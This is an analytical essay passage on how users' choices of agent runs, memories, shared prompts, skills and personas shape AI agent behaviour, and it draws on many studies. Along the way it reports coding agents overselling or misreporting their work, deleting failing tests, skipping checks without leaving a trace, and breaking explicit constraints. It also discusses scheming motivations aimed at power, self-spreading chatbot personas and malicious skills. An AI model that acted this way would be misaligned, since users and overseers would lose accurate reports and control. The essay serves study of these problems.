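| Runs that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, but the ranking of the storage methods is still useful. Storing every run was worse than storing nothing new. Storing only correct runs was best in all three cases, but it required a known answer, which a user rarely has. A user's approval is probably closer to the language model's. Storing the runs that the language model approved helped a lot with patient records, but it made the driving agent perform worse than it did with no new memories.

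Deleting bad memories also depends on good judgement. Xiong and colleagues tried removing records that had led to poor results on later tasks. The network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent when they judged those results against the known answers, but fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent when a language model judged them.

Stored lessons carry an extra risk, because a lesson from one task may be wrong for the next. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that kept only records of past runs with agents that kept only lessons, meaning the rules and summaries they had drawn from those records. The tests used three models in simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. After ten rounds, agents with only lessons succeeded on 49.0 per cent of new tasks, and those with only records on 53.5 per cent. The best results, 59.9 per cent,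 came from agents that kept the records, drew up fresh guidance for each task when it seemed useful, and discarded it afterwards.

Wang and colleagues ran a comparison that changed only whether the agent stored its guidance or discarded it. Discarding it raised the success rate in all four settings, from 26.7 to 54.7 per cent in one and from 92.7 to 96.0 per cent in another. They also describe how a faulty lesson in stored guidance could return after someone deletes it. The lesson shapes the agent's runs while it is in memory, and the records of those runs remain after the deletion, so the agent may draw the same lesson from them again. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that discarding guidance helps, because it consists of associations between earlier and later lessons.

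Even accurate memories can influence the wrong task. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes agents that remember a user as fast-moving or tolerant of risk, then quietly change how a tool validates its input, how much it logs or whether it asks for approval. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared biased memories with neutral ones to separate the effect of their content from that of having any memory. The biased memories made tool calls worse in every model tested, even when standard memory software decided what to store and retrieve. A remark about being in a hurry could therefore make an agent more likely to skip a check weeks later, when the user has plenty of time.

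A memory can also change each time the software rewrites it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One summary changes the entry to "likes spicy food", another changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings. The breeder's equation leaves out this kind of change because it assumes that offspring differ from their parents' passed-on traits only by chance. If summaries consistently exaggerate, an agent's behaviour can move steadily in one direction even though no user preferred the more extreme version.

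## Sharing prompts, skills and personas that got results

A line in an instruction file affects only its owner's runs until she shares it. The developer with the flaky test posted hers on a programming forum, where strangers could paste it into their own files. The later runs of anyone who copies the line also inherit it.

Several things must happen for the line to spread. First, the developer has to notice that it seemed to help. She did because a failing test then passed, but if the line had prevented a mistake instead, she would have had nothing to notice. She also has to think the success is worth posting, which favours striking demonstrations over modest, reliable time savings. Whether other users find the post depends largely on the forum's ranking and her reputation. They are more likely to copy the line if they can paste it in without changing anything else. Some will alter it to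 fit their own projects, perhaps cutting the part that helped. A user who then gets a good result may post the altered version, which can spread in the same way.

Most people decide whether to read and copy a prompt, skill or persona before trying it, so its actual usefulness has little influence on that decision. *SkillTester* (2026) notes that people often choose skills by popularity, ranking, the developer's reputation or the documentation. One of the largest collections, skills.sh, ranks skills by usage and warns that it can't guarantee their quality or security.

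### Fifty successes from useless prompts

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a difficult task, each with a different prompt, and the agent succeeds 5 per cent of the time whatever the prompt. About 50 people succeed. If they all post their prompts and the others post nothing, a reader will find about 50 prompts that were each followed by a success, but anyone who copies one will still have only a 5 per cent chance of succeeding.

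A few reports of failure would hardly help. If 2 per cent of the people who failed also posted, they would add 19 posts, and 50 of the 69 posts (72 per cent) would still report a success.

Replies can make chance successes look like evidence that a prompt works. Suppose 20 readers try each of the 50 prompts, and everyone who succeeds replies that it worked. About 18 prompts will get no replies and readers will stop seeing them, while about four will get three or more replies. Those four will look well tested, although they are as useless as the rest.

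Replies are some evidence of a prompt's quality if some prompts work better than others. If one of the 50 doubled the chance of success to 10 per cent, it would get three or more replies about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent for each useless prompt. A prompt with that many replies would have about an 8 per cent chance of being the good one, up from 2 per cent. Readers would learn far more if they also knew how many people had tried each prompt.

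Public collections also lose failures when people delete them. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) crawled two marketplaces in December 2025 and had to exclude 7,353 skills, 17.3 per cent of the total, because their repositories no longer existed. The paper suggests that malicious skills were more likely than others to disappear. If so, the remaining skills look safer than the full set that users could once install.

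### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Copying what worked can still produce improvement, even if nobody knows why it worked. In a 2019 experiment, French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. They worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and saw the previous student's last two designs, along with their results. Each student then answered ten questions about which of two wheels would reach the bottom first.

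The wheels' average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, which closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap to the fastest possible wheel. The students' understanding of the wheels did not improve, as the average score on the questions was 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Speed improved at about the same rate. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights sit to the axle and where the centre of mass lies, but most of the theories were irrelevant or covered only one of these factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, partly because they tried a narrower range of designs. An explanation posted with a prompt might similarly discourage people from trying anything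 it doesn't mention.

The students had much better feedback than people who copy prompts. They knew the speed of every wheel they inherited, including the slow ones, and a wheel would run at much the same speed if tested again. Someone reading a forum usually sees one success by an agent that might fail on the next run. The experiment shows that people can improve a design without understanding it when they have reliable scores, but it gives much less reason to expect improvement when they see only occasional successes.

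### How skills spread

Skills leave a better record than loose prompts because the version-control system Git dates every change to a file. Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used these dates to infer which repositories had probably copied skills from which others. The data cover 2.19 million cases of a repository acquiring a skill in the first ten months of the current skill format.

Developers copied whole catalogues or bundles of skills far more often than single skills. A useless skill can therefore spread because it shares a folder with something useful. Geneticists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a gene becomes common because it lies close to a beneficial one.

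Developers were more likely to copy skill files from sources that others had already copied. When they copied a bundle of 10 to 99 files, the odds of choosing a source roughly tripled with each doubling of its past copies, holding its size, age and GitHub popularity constant. Some of these sources may have been better, but this pattern would also let a lucky early lead grow.

In *GitSkills* (2026), the dataset that Seddik used, 50.5 per cent of skill files are exact copies of another file. Only 20.9 per cent of copies followed a later edit to their source, so most copies keep a fault after the author corrects it. Seddik also found that skills in folders for other agents often name tools that only Claude Code provides. Anyone who tested such a skill would probably have noticed the problem, which suggests that many people copy skills without testing them.

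Seddik's method is better at showing how skills were distributed than who wrote them. Among skills whose true source had been recorded by an installer, it identified that source only 26.7 per cent of the time. It usually attributed the skill to a catalogue that also held it.

### Whether shared skills help

Skill collections have grown quickly. *Context Matters* (2026) counted 86,800 skills on skills.sh on 9 March 2026. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that the site listed more than 1.55 million by September. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,014,000 across GitHub, marketplaces and partner collections, although some skills may appear in more than one source.

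Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills that experts had selected for each task. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know more of the standard procedures. Results got worse on 13 tasks, typically because the skill prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method. Three of the combinations also wrote their own skills before starting, and scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills.

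These figures are weak evidence about the average public skill, because the experts matched the skills to the tasks and the researchers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

Han and colleagues tested skills more like those users would find themselves. They took 98 software skills from a marketplace's category leaderboards, wrote ten tasks for each, and ran each task with and without the skill on four combinations of model and agent software. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6 per cent without the skills to 76.9 per cent with them. Four skills helped, two did harm, and the other 92 had no statistically significant effect. With 98 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about five skills would appear to help or harm by chance, so some of those six results may not be real.

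The largest gain came from a skill for Viper, a library that manages a program's settings, which raised the average share of checks passed by 17.7 percentage points. This gain is probably real, because the researchers could see how it happened. Without the skill, half of the runs wrote their own code instead of adding the library. The most harmful skill lowered the share by 17.0 points, and some of its templates led agents to ignore explicit instructions about where to put files.

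The researchers based the tasks on each skill's own text, which should have favoured the skills. The lack of benefit is fairly strong evidence that a place on a leaderboard doesn't mean a skill is useful, at least in software. The study didn't test less popular skills, so it doesn't show whether they are any worse.

A skill that helped its author may also fail for someone else. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) lists assumptions about the author's computer, excessive length and weak descriptions among the common faults. In Han and colleagues' tests, a skill's effect with one combination of model and software was almost unrelated to its effect with another. Most effects were close to zero, so much of this variation is probably noise, but the result still gives users little reason to trust a success posted by someone with a different agent.

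### Whether popular skills are better or safer

GitHub users can star a repository, which both bookmarks it and publicly signals approval. Stars are a poor guide to the quality of skills. *SkillsVote* (2026) filtered more than 1.68 million skills for valid format, uniqueness and quality, and those that remained were only slightly more likely to come from repositories with many stars. Stars don't predict copying well either. Seddik found that ranking repositories by how often others had already copied from them identified four times as many later copies as ranking them by stars.

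In *Beyond Maliciousness*, the most useful comparison on safety, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and grouped them by popularity. They used language models to look separately for signs of malicious intent and for risk, meaning how much damage a skill could do with the access it uses, whatever its author intended.

| Marketplace and measure | Least popular group | Middle group | Most popular group |
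|---|---|---|---|
| skillsmp (stars), malicious signs | 5.8% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| ClawHub (downloads), malicious signs | 4.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| skillsmp (stars), risk | 35.5% | 38.0% | 42.6% |
| ClawHub (downloads), risk | 62.4% | 68.5% | 69.6% |

More popular skills were less likely to show signs of malice on ClawHub, but not on skillsmp. They were riskier on both, probably because widely used skills do more and need more access. Pandey and colleagues excluded the most popular skills and the unused ones, so the figures describe the middle of each market.

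Studies conflict on whether popular skills are safer. *SkillProbe* (2026) examined the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub and passed only 9.9 per cent without any findings, and the mix of verdicts was about the same at every level of popularity. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found almost no critical problems among the top 100 on skills.sh, compared with rates of up to 10.9 per cent across all of ClawHub, but differences between the two sites may explain some of that gap. Seddik's data also give some reassurance, since skills with risky features had reached fewer repositories than they would have if those features were spread among skills at random (28.6 per cent against 41.1).

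Scanners disagree partly because they define a problem differently. *Context Matters* reports that the marketplaces' own scanners marked as suspicious 46.8 per cent of skills on ClawHub, 23 per cent on skills.sh and 6 per cent on SkillsDirectory. Popularity may help screen out some malicious skills at the very top of a ranking, but it isn't a reliable sign that a skill is safe.

### When a less useful prompt spreads faster

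The number of new users that each user of a prompt brings in depends on three quantities:

new users per user = chance of success × chance that a successful user posts × people who try it per post

Suppose a dull prompt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of successful users post about it. A spectacular prompt succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of successful users post. If 100 people try a prompt after each post, each user of the dull prompt brings in 0.6 new users on average, and each user of the spectacular one brings in 1.5. If both prompts start with 1,000 users, the dull one gets about 80 new users in the fifth round and the spectacular one about 7,600. A higher success rate helps a prompt spread, but a large enough difference in posting rates can outweigh it.

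An agent's behaviour can affect how likely users are to post about it. In March 2025, Raymond Douglas argued this about chatbot personas, the characters a model takes on in conversation. Douglas imagined a persona that believes it is conscious but denies it, and asks the user to delete the conversation and never mention it. Such personas might be as common as those that urge users to spread the word, but hardly anyone would hear about them. Only the personas that urge sharing would appear in posts, and those posts shape other users' expectations and, if developers train on them, later models.

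### Personas that users repost

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes what may be a real example. In April 2025, many ChatGPT users, mostly of GPT-4o, began reporting on Reddit that their chatbot had "awakened". The personas talked at length about spirals, self-awareness and AI rights, and chatbot-written text soon filled the users' accounts. Many users also shared what Lopez calls seeds, short prompts that evoke a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others kept or shared spores, longer records that let a particular persona continue in a new conversation or on another model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, and about half the time they produced a persona of the same general kind.

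Lopez found the cases by reading hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. In the comments, Lopez reports recording 115 cases and guesses that the total is between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Lopez considers most of the relationships harmful, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, but describes some as benign and says psychosis was the exception.

Lopez searched for people who had posted, so the cases can't show how often such a persona leads its user to post. They leave out people who tried a seed without effect, like the 950 silent people in the earlier example, and people who kept their persona private. Without a comparison group, it is also unclear whether the traits Lopez noticed in these users, such as an interest in mysticism, made them more susceptible or just more likely to post in these communities.

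The commenter nostalgebraist objects that Lopez says too little about why people spread the text. If they believe a sentient being needs their help, posting on its behalf may be misguided, but it is understandable. An account of Christianity that treated the Bible only as text that gets people to copy it would omit that Christians believe it. Another commenter replies that claims that help a text spread will become common whether or not they are true. The two views are compatible, but nostalgebraist is right that predicting which texts will spread requires knowing what people believe and why they act on it.

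### Whether the text or the persona replicates

Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* that the pattern of text is what gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it. A persona could therefore be friendly and sincere while the text that evokes it spreads in a way that harms its users, and judging the persona by its manner would miss that harm.

Douglas draws on the biology of parasites to predict that how much harm a text does will depend on how it spreads. Text that depends on a long private relationship should do less harm, because a user in crisis may stop using the chatbot. Text that spreads through public posts can do more, because the user only has to stay well enough to post. If selection is strong, different routes should produce distinct varieties. Douglas writes that it will be evidence against strong selection if the personas still look much the same in late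 2026, although a small population might not have gone through enough rounds of copying to diverge. Nobody appears to have published the data needed to check this.

The prediction also depends on inheritance, because selection can shape seeds over time only if a change in one seed carries over to the personas it evokes and to the seeds that those personas and their users write next. A commenter on Lopez's essay doubts that much carries over, and compares seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion transmits very little information because the other proteins could already misfold in that way. Likewise, a seed may only trigger a tendency towards this persona that the model already has, in which case seeds could spread widely without evolving.

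Lopez's impression that the same themes arose independently for many users fits this explanation. Against it, one user reports that a short text recreated the same persona in models from five companies, but nobody checked how similar the personas were. A better test would be to alter a seed and check whether the change appears in later seeds.

Some of Douglas's critics reject the evolutionary comparison altogether. One points out that training determines a model's weights and that copies of a model are exact, so models have no mutations for selection to act on. This is true of models, but Douglas's argument is about text, which people alter as they copy it. Another says that new cases largely stopped once GPT-4o was gone. If so, habits trained into GPT-4o probably mattered more than the seeds, which should otherwise have kept spreading through other models. Lopez had also seen activity slow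 in August 2025, when OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o, though some new cases still appeared. Both observations are impressions rather than counts.

### Text that reproduces itself

Experiments at LMU Munich show that text can keep reproducing itself without users. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues repeatedly gave a language model its last output as its next prompt. They counted a text as self-replicating once identical copies recurred at regular intervals. The smallest of their three models, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen, typically reached this point after 13 steps. TinyDolphin, about twice the size, took 21, and the much larger Mistral 7B took 191. The surviving texts were often polite offers of help, which naturally prompt similar offers in reply.

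The researchers also built a "soup", a small set of texts in which a randomly chosen model repeatedly rewrites one text after reading others. A soup that started with texts in several languages soon contained only English, because TinyDolphin answered in English whatever it read. Another started with passages from the Declaration of Human Rights and after hundreds of messages consisted of comments on faulty code for a web page.

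All three models are tiny by current standards, and the largest took longest to fall into repetition, so stronger models may behave differently. Also, no one chose between the texts, as people do when they decide what to repost. The soups settled on whatever the models already tended to produce, which is closer to the prion account than to the idea of a prompt improving as people pass it on.

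## Whether users select goals or only results

A prompt can spread because of one useful sentence and carry several useless ones along with it. In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober introduced the terms "selection for" and "selection of" to describe this kind of difference. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if organisms with it do better on average for any reason. Sober explains in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) that only selection for a trait is a claim about causes.

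*From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes Sober's illustration, a toy with four stacked platforms. Each platform has holes in it, and the holes are widest at the top and narrowest at the bottom. Balls of various sizes start on the top platform, and shaking the toy sends the smallest ones to the bottom. The smallest balls are also green. The toy selects for small size, because size determines which balls fit through the holes. It also selects green balls, but not for being green, since a small red ball would fall just as far and a large green one would stay at the top.

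Users select for results they find acceptable. Their choices favour an agent's goal only indirectly, to the extent that it comes with acceptable results.

Luque objects that a filter is a poor model of natural selection because the balls in the toy never reproduce. The toy therefore fits retrying and choosing better than keeping and sharing, but Sober's distinction applies to all four.

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, argues that experiments can separate two traits that always occur together. He is replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who argued that natural selection, having no mind, cannot favour one such trait over the other. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. An experimenter could muffle the noise without affecting the pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see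 which change harmed the animal. Researchers could do much the same with agent runs, for example by changing a run's summary while leaving the work alone.

### How much selection reaches the goal

Suppose users accept 90 per cent of runs with a tidy summary and 60 per cent of the rest, and react to nothing else. The acceptance ratio for tidy summaries is then 1.5. Now suppose some runs have a different goal, and that a share s₁ of those runs have a tidy summary, compared with a share s₀ of the others. The acceptance ratio for the goal is

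(0.6 + 0.3 s₁) / (0.6 + 0.3 s₀)

If 80 per cent of runs with the goal have tidy summaries and 50 per cent of runs without it do, the ratio is 0.84/0.75, or 1.12. If tidy summaries are equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1.

The difference between ratios of 1.5 and 1.12 becomes large once selection is cumulative. With perfect inheritance, a trait that starts in 2 per cent of runs and has a ratio of 1.5 spreads to more than half of all runs in ten rounds. A goal with a ratio of 1.12 takes 35 rounds, or eight months if the user revises her setup once a week. The supplier will probably have replaced the model by then.

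### Motivations that behave alike

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies similar reasoning to training. Training can strengthen patterns such as motivations, which favour whatever actions the AI expects to lead to a certain outcome. Like a goal, a motivation in this sense only describes behaviour.

The essay works out how strongly training favours a motivation by tracing how far the actions it would lead to increase the motivation's later influence. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model. Some of the tests are wrong. An agent motivated to write correct code will fail them, so it gets less reward than an agent that passes every test by any available means.

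Several quite different motivations could earn the maximum reward:

- A fitness-seeker aims for selection itself, or for something that leads directly to it, such as the reward.
- A schemer has some later aim, such as long-term power, and performs well in training because it needs to be selected to pursue that aim.
- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, which together happen to earn the maximum.

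If all three produce the same behaviour in training, the reward favours them equally, but they may act differently later. According to the essay, a fitness-seeker would probably keep following whatever incentives are nearby, and a schemer would probably try to gain power. A kludge's behaviour depends on which motivations it contains.

Something other than selection must then determine which motivation develops. The essay calls these other influences implicit priors and compares the process to Bayesian updating. If motivations are equally successful, selection doesn't change their prior odds. The priors include habits learned from human text, a possible advantage for motivations that are simpler to represent, and a possible advantage for quick rules over long chains of reasoning. These priors favor different motivations, and the essay doesn't say how much each one counts.

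Developers can sometimes change the incentives to distinguish motivations that look alike. The essay describes tests in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that seeks reward would accept, while one that seeks lasting influence would decline because accepting would prompt the developers to retrain it. Like Sober's heart experiment, these tests separate two things that normally occur together.

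### What carries over from training to users

The argument about equal selection applies unchanged to users. A user who sees two identical results has no basis for preferring one agent's goal to the other's.

Accepting a run differs from training, however, because it doesn't change the model. A user can change what later runs aim for only by choosing another model or by keeping text that affects the agent's goal, such as an instruction to get the tests passing as quickly as possible. The essay's model applies directly where a company trains on users' reactions, as Cursor and OpenAI have done.

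Users also exert much weaker selection than training does. Training scores a huge number of attempts, while a user judges a handful and often cannot tell whether a good result came from the setup or from luck. In ordinary use, an agent's goal should therefore come mostly from the supplier's training and the user's own instructions, rather than from the user's choices among runs.

The essay's short discussion of cultural selection is the part closest to users' habits. It considers a hypothetical memory that every copy of an AI can read and write. The notes in this memory affect behaviour, so predicting the behaviour requires knowing which notes survive. The essay suggests that a similar process helps explain the "MechaHitler" persona that the chatbot Grok adopted. It also raises the worry that shared memory would favour schemers, because AIs with long-term aims have the most reason to shape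 what later copies do. This would require an agent to write notes for that purpose, and users or memory software to keep them.

The essay's author has since said that the model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of its motivations. The author also expects cultural processes to become more important once AIs are coherent enough to sustain them, and thinks that current systems mostly are not, because their errors build up over very long tasks. If so, the agents users select among today are unlikely to develop their goals much through notes and shared text, though better memory could change that.

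### Four places where a goal can show

Two coding agents might have different goals, with one behaving in ways that tend to get faults fixed and the other in ways that tend to get work accepted. On most tasks they do the same thing, because fixing the fault is the easiest way to get the work accepted. The table gives illustrative acceptance rates for runs where the different goals lead them to behave differently. Differences that show in the result have two rows, one for those users dislike and one for those they like.

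| Where the difference shows | What the acceptance-seeking agent does | Users accept | Users accept other runs | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the result, unwelcome | Deletes the failing test | 10% | 60% | 0.17 |
| In the result, welcome | Praises the user's design | 75% | 60% | 1.25 |
| Only in the trajectory | Skips a check but writes the same summary | 57% | 60% | 0.95 |
| After acceptance | Writes a fix that breaks next month | 60% | 60% | 1 |
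| Never | Nothing different on any task it gets | 60% | 60% | 1 |

Users can select strongly for or against a goal that shows in the result, depending on what they like. The simulated customers who gave high ratings for unwarranted refunds were selecting for the wrong behaviour, even though they could see it.

If the difference shows only in the trajectory, the ratio depends on how many users read trajectories. The figure of 0.95 assumes that one user in twenty does so and rejects every run with a skipped check. A small advantage elsewhere would outweigh this. For example, if skipping the check also led to a cleaner summary, and this raised the ratio to 1.5 among users who don't read the trajectory, the overall ratio would be about 1.43. If more users read trajectories, they would reject more runs with visible skipped checks, but they would still miss corner-cutting that left no sign there.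 Agents that cut corners without leaving a sign would therefore have an advantage over agents that left one.

A user who finds a fault after accepting a result can still drop the setup that produced it. Suppose she finds 30 per cent of the faults she missed at acceptance, and in half of those cases blames the setup and drops it. She then keeps 85 per cent of the setups that produced these faults, so the ratio for what she keeps is 0.85. She will blame the setup only if she connects the fault with a choice she made weeks earlier. Dropping the setup also does little about copies she has already shared, since most copies of a public skill never receive their author's later corrections.

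Two agents that would behave identically in every possible situation have the same goal. The agents in the last row would behave differently in some situation, such as one where they could cut corners unnoticed, but that situation never arises in the user's work. Her selection therefore favors neither agent, however demanding she is.

Even when selection neither favours nor disfavours a trait, the trait's share can change by chance, especially in a small group. In the simplest models of genetic drift, a neutral variant's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share. Suppose one of a company's 50 setups makes an agent care more about acceptance than about fixing faults, and people copy setups without regard to this. There is then a 2 per cent chance that all the company's setups will eventually descend from that one.

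The goal may also spread because it happens to be in the same setup as a useful line. Such coincidences would roughly cancel out across thousands of independent setups, but not among the descendants of one popular file. Users would then be selecting the goal the way the toy selects green balls, even though the goal has no effect on the results they judge.

### What users object to

Developers complain about an agent's conduct as well as its code. Tang and colleagues classified the 16,118 breakdowns they found, giving some more than one label. In 38.33 per cent, the agent broke an explicit constraint, for example by ignoring a request to mark tasks as done only after approval. In 22.58 per cent, it misreported its own work, usually by claiming that unfinished or unverified work had succeeded. Faulty code accounted for 17.82 per cent.

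So users judge more than whether the program runs, but developers discovered many of the misreports by using the product. An agent would say that a feature worked, and the developer would try it, find that it didn't, and complain about the false report. The data were therefore much less likely to include false claims about things the developer had no reason to try.

The method excludes any conduct that nobody objected to. In the first pass, a language model identified 29,896 possible breakdowns, and a second pass rejected 13,778 of them as unsupported. Some of the rejected records described behaviour that the model labelled improper but the developer had not complained about. These records would be a good place to look for conduct that users tolerate. Tang and colleagues also warn that the method misses some kinds of conduct more than others, since people tend to complain about broken constraints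 but quietly repair small coding mistakes themselves.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns became less frequent per user message, but broken constraints and misreports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest as one explanation that training rewards correct code and apparent completion, which are easier to measure than honesty or obedience to a developer's rules. Users who accept whatever seems to work would add to this effect, but the trend can't show that they did. Nor did misreports necessarily become more common, since breakdowns as a whole became less frequent.

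### What passes without objection

The research organisation Transluce looked for misleading claims whether or not the user complained. In its *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a language model compared what agents told users with the tool outputs in 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. In 34.7 per cent of sessions, the agent oversold its work, making it sound more complete or better tested than the record supported. Transluce rated 1.8 per cent of sessions as severe. In a milder example, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had good reason to think the link was there, and the user could check by looking.

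Here the difference shows almost only in the trajectory, and such cases seem to be common. Tang and colleagues' figures imply that users objected to about 3,640 misreports in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18 per cent of sessions contained one, about half of Transluce's rate. The comparison is rough, because the samples only partly overlap and Transluce also counted unverified claims that may have been true. Users have no reason to object to a claim that turns out to be true, even if the agent was guessing, so selecting runs by their results does little to discourage guessing.

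Users may also knowingly accept an agent breaking procedure when they like the outcome. Transluce found sessions in which an agent skipped a project's required process and the user just asked for more changes, which may have been tacit consent. If users reward the outcome regardless of how the agent got there, the acceptance ratio for breaking procedure could be above 1 even among users who can see the violation. Transluce didn't count how often this happened, so the size of the effect is unknown.

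Security flaws are a clearer example of something users rarely see when they accept code. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, which searches code for known kinds of weakness, on the files in each SWE-chat commit before and after the change. They compared three types of session, grouped by who wrote the committed code.

| Who wrote the committed code | New flaws per 1,000 added lines | Turns with pushback |
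|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 | about 46% |
| People and the agent | 0.15 | about 46% |
| Almost entirely the agent | 0.47 | about 46% |

Security flaws were nearly four times as common in code written almost entirely by agents as in code written only by people, yet users pushed back no more often. Users committed 65.0 per cent of the agent's lines when it wrote almost all the code, compared with 55.9 per cent when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say this might reflect better work or less scrutiny. The security figures make less scrutiny somewhat more plausible, although a program can do exactly what its user wants and still be insecure.

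The 0.47 figure probably rests on much less code than the others. The rate across all commits was 0.13, which is so close to the rate for people that code written almost entirely by agents can have made up only a few per cent of the added lines. People may also give agents different kinds of work. Baumann and colleagues scanned only code that users had committed, so the data don't show whether discarded code had more flaws or fewer. The acceptance ratio for a security flaw is therefore unknown, though a value near 1 is a reasonable guess for flaws with no visible effect.

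The broadest evidence on unnoticed failures comes from ordinary chat. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to classify 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found a failure of some kind in 63 per cent. In 79 per cent of these failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, while 12 per cent were visible and 9 per cent were mixed. Common invisible failures included confident wrong answers that the user accepted and plausible answers to a question the user hadn't meant to ask.

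The 79 per cent figure probably overstates how much users miss. In 63 per cent of the conversations, the user sent only one message and may have noticed the mistake but left without complaining. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was still 50 per cent. The chatbots were also older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests and found far fewer failures, though most were still invisible. But the original users never saw the new answers, so that test can't show whether they would have objected.

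### How closely users watch

Users see a small and shrinking part of what agents do. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026 with 13 million sessions and 761 million language model calls, or about 59 calls per session. Users sent few messages, and the agent carried out a long series of steps by itself after each one.

How carefully people inspect a step depends on how the tool presents it. Claude Code used to ask permission by default before running many commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. The high approval rate is partly justified because most commands are harmless, but the difference suggests that people think harder about a plan, which describes the work in terms they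 care about, than about the latest of several dozen commands.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic checker, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, since the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

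If the testers approved ordinary commands as often as real users do, the acceptance ratio for a dangerous command would be about 0.89, rising to about 0.98 after 50 requests. Approving commands individually would therefore barely work as a filter by the end of a long session.

Experienced users rely less on approving individual steps, but they interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's February 2026 study of its own users, summarised in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, found that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to wait for signs of trouble and then step in. This should work well when an agent visibly edits the wrong files, but poorly when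 it leaves out a check, because the user sees no sign of the omission.

### Separating goals from results by experiment

None of these studies measures selection for a goal. Measuring it would require something like Sober's heart experiment. Researchers could make four versions of each completed run, with the check done or skipped and the summary tidy or untidy, then randomly assign the versions to users. If acceptance depended only on the summary, users would be selecting for tidiness, and any increase in skipped checks would be a side effect, because skipped checks and tidy summaries usually occur together.

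The number of runs the experiment needs would depend on what users can see. It would take about a dozen runs of each kind to detect the difference between 10 and 60 per cent acceptance, as with the deleted test, but about 4,200 of each to detect the difference between 57 and 60 per cent, as with the skipped check. A company with millions of users could easily collect that many, but an academic group would struggle.

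Even a clear result would concern only one behaviour, whereas a goal affects behaviour in many situations. To learn whether users favour agents that seek acceptance, researchers would need tasks in which fixing the fault and pleasing the user require different actions. They would then test the configurations users keep and those users discard on new tasks of that kind, to see whether the kept ones produce more acceptance-seeking.

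## How consistently different users select

An experiment on thousands of users would give an average acceptance ratio, but an average of 1 could mean either that users don't care about a trait or that half of them like it and half dislike it.

### Opposed preferences in a pool and in private

Some users are pleased when an agent tidies nearby code while fixing a bug, and others are annoyed. Suppose the agent does this in 2 per cent of its runs. Suppose also that half the users accept 90 per cent of those runs, the other half accept 30 per cent, and all users accept 60 per cent of the other runs.

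If a company trains one agent on all these choices, the two groups' preferences cancel out. On average, users accept 60 per cent of the runs with extra tidying, the same as for other runs, so the acceptance ratio is 1 and the share of runs with extra tidying stays at 2 per cent.

If each user keeps a private setup instead, the ratio is 1.5 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. With perfect inheritance, each group's odds multiply by its ratio every round, as they did for instruction files.

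| Round | Shared pool | Private setups of users who like tidying | Private setups of users who dislike it | Average of private setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
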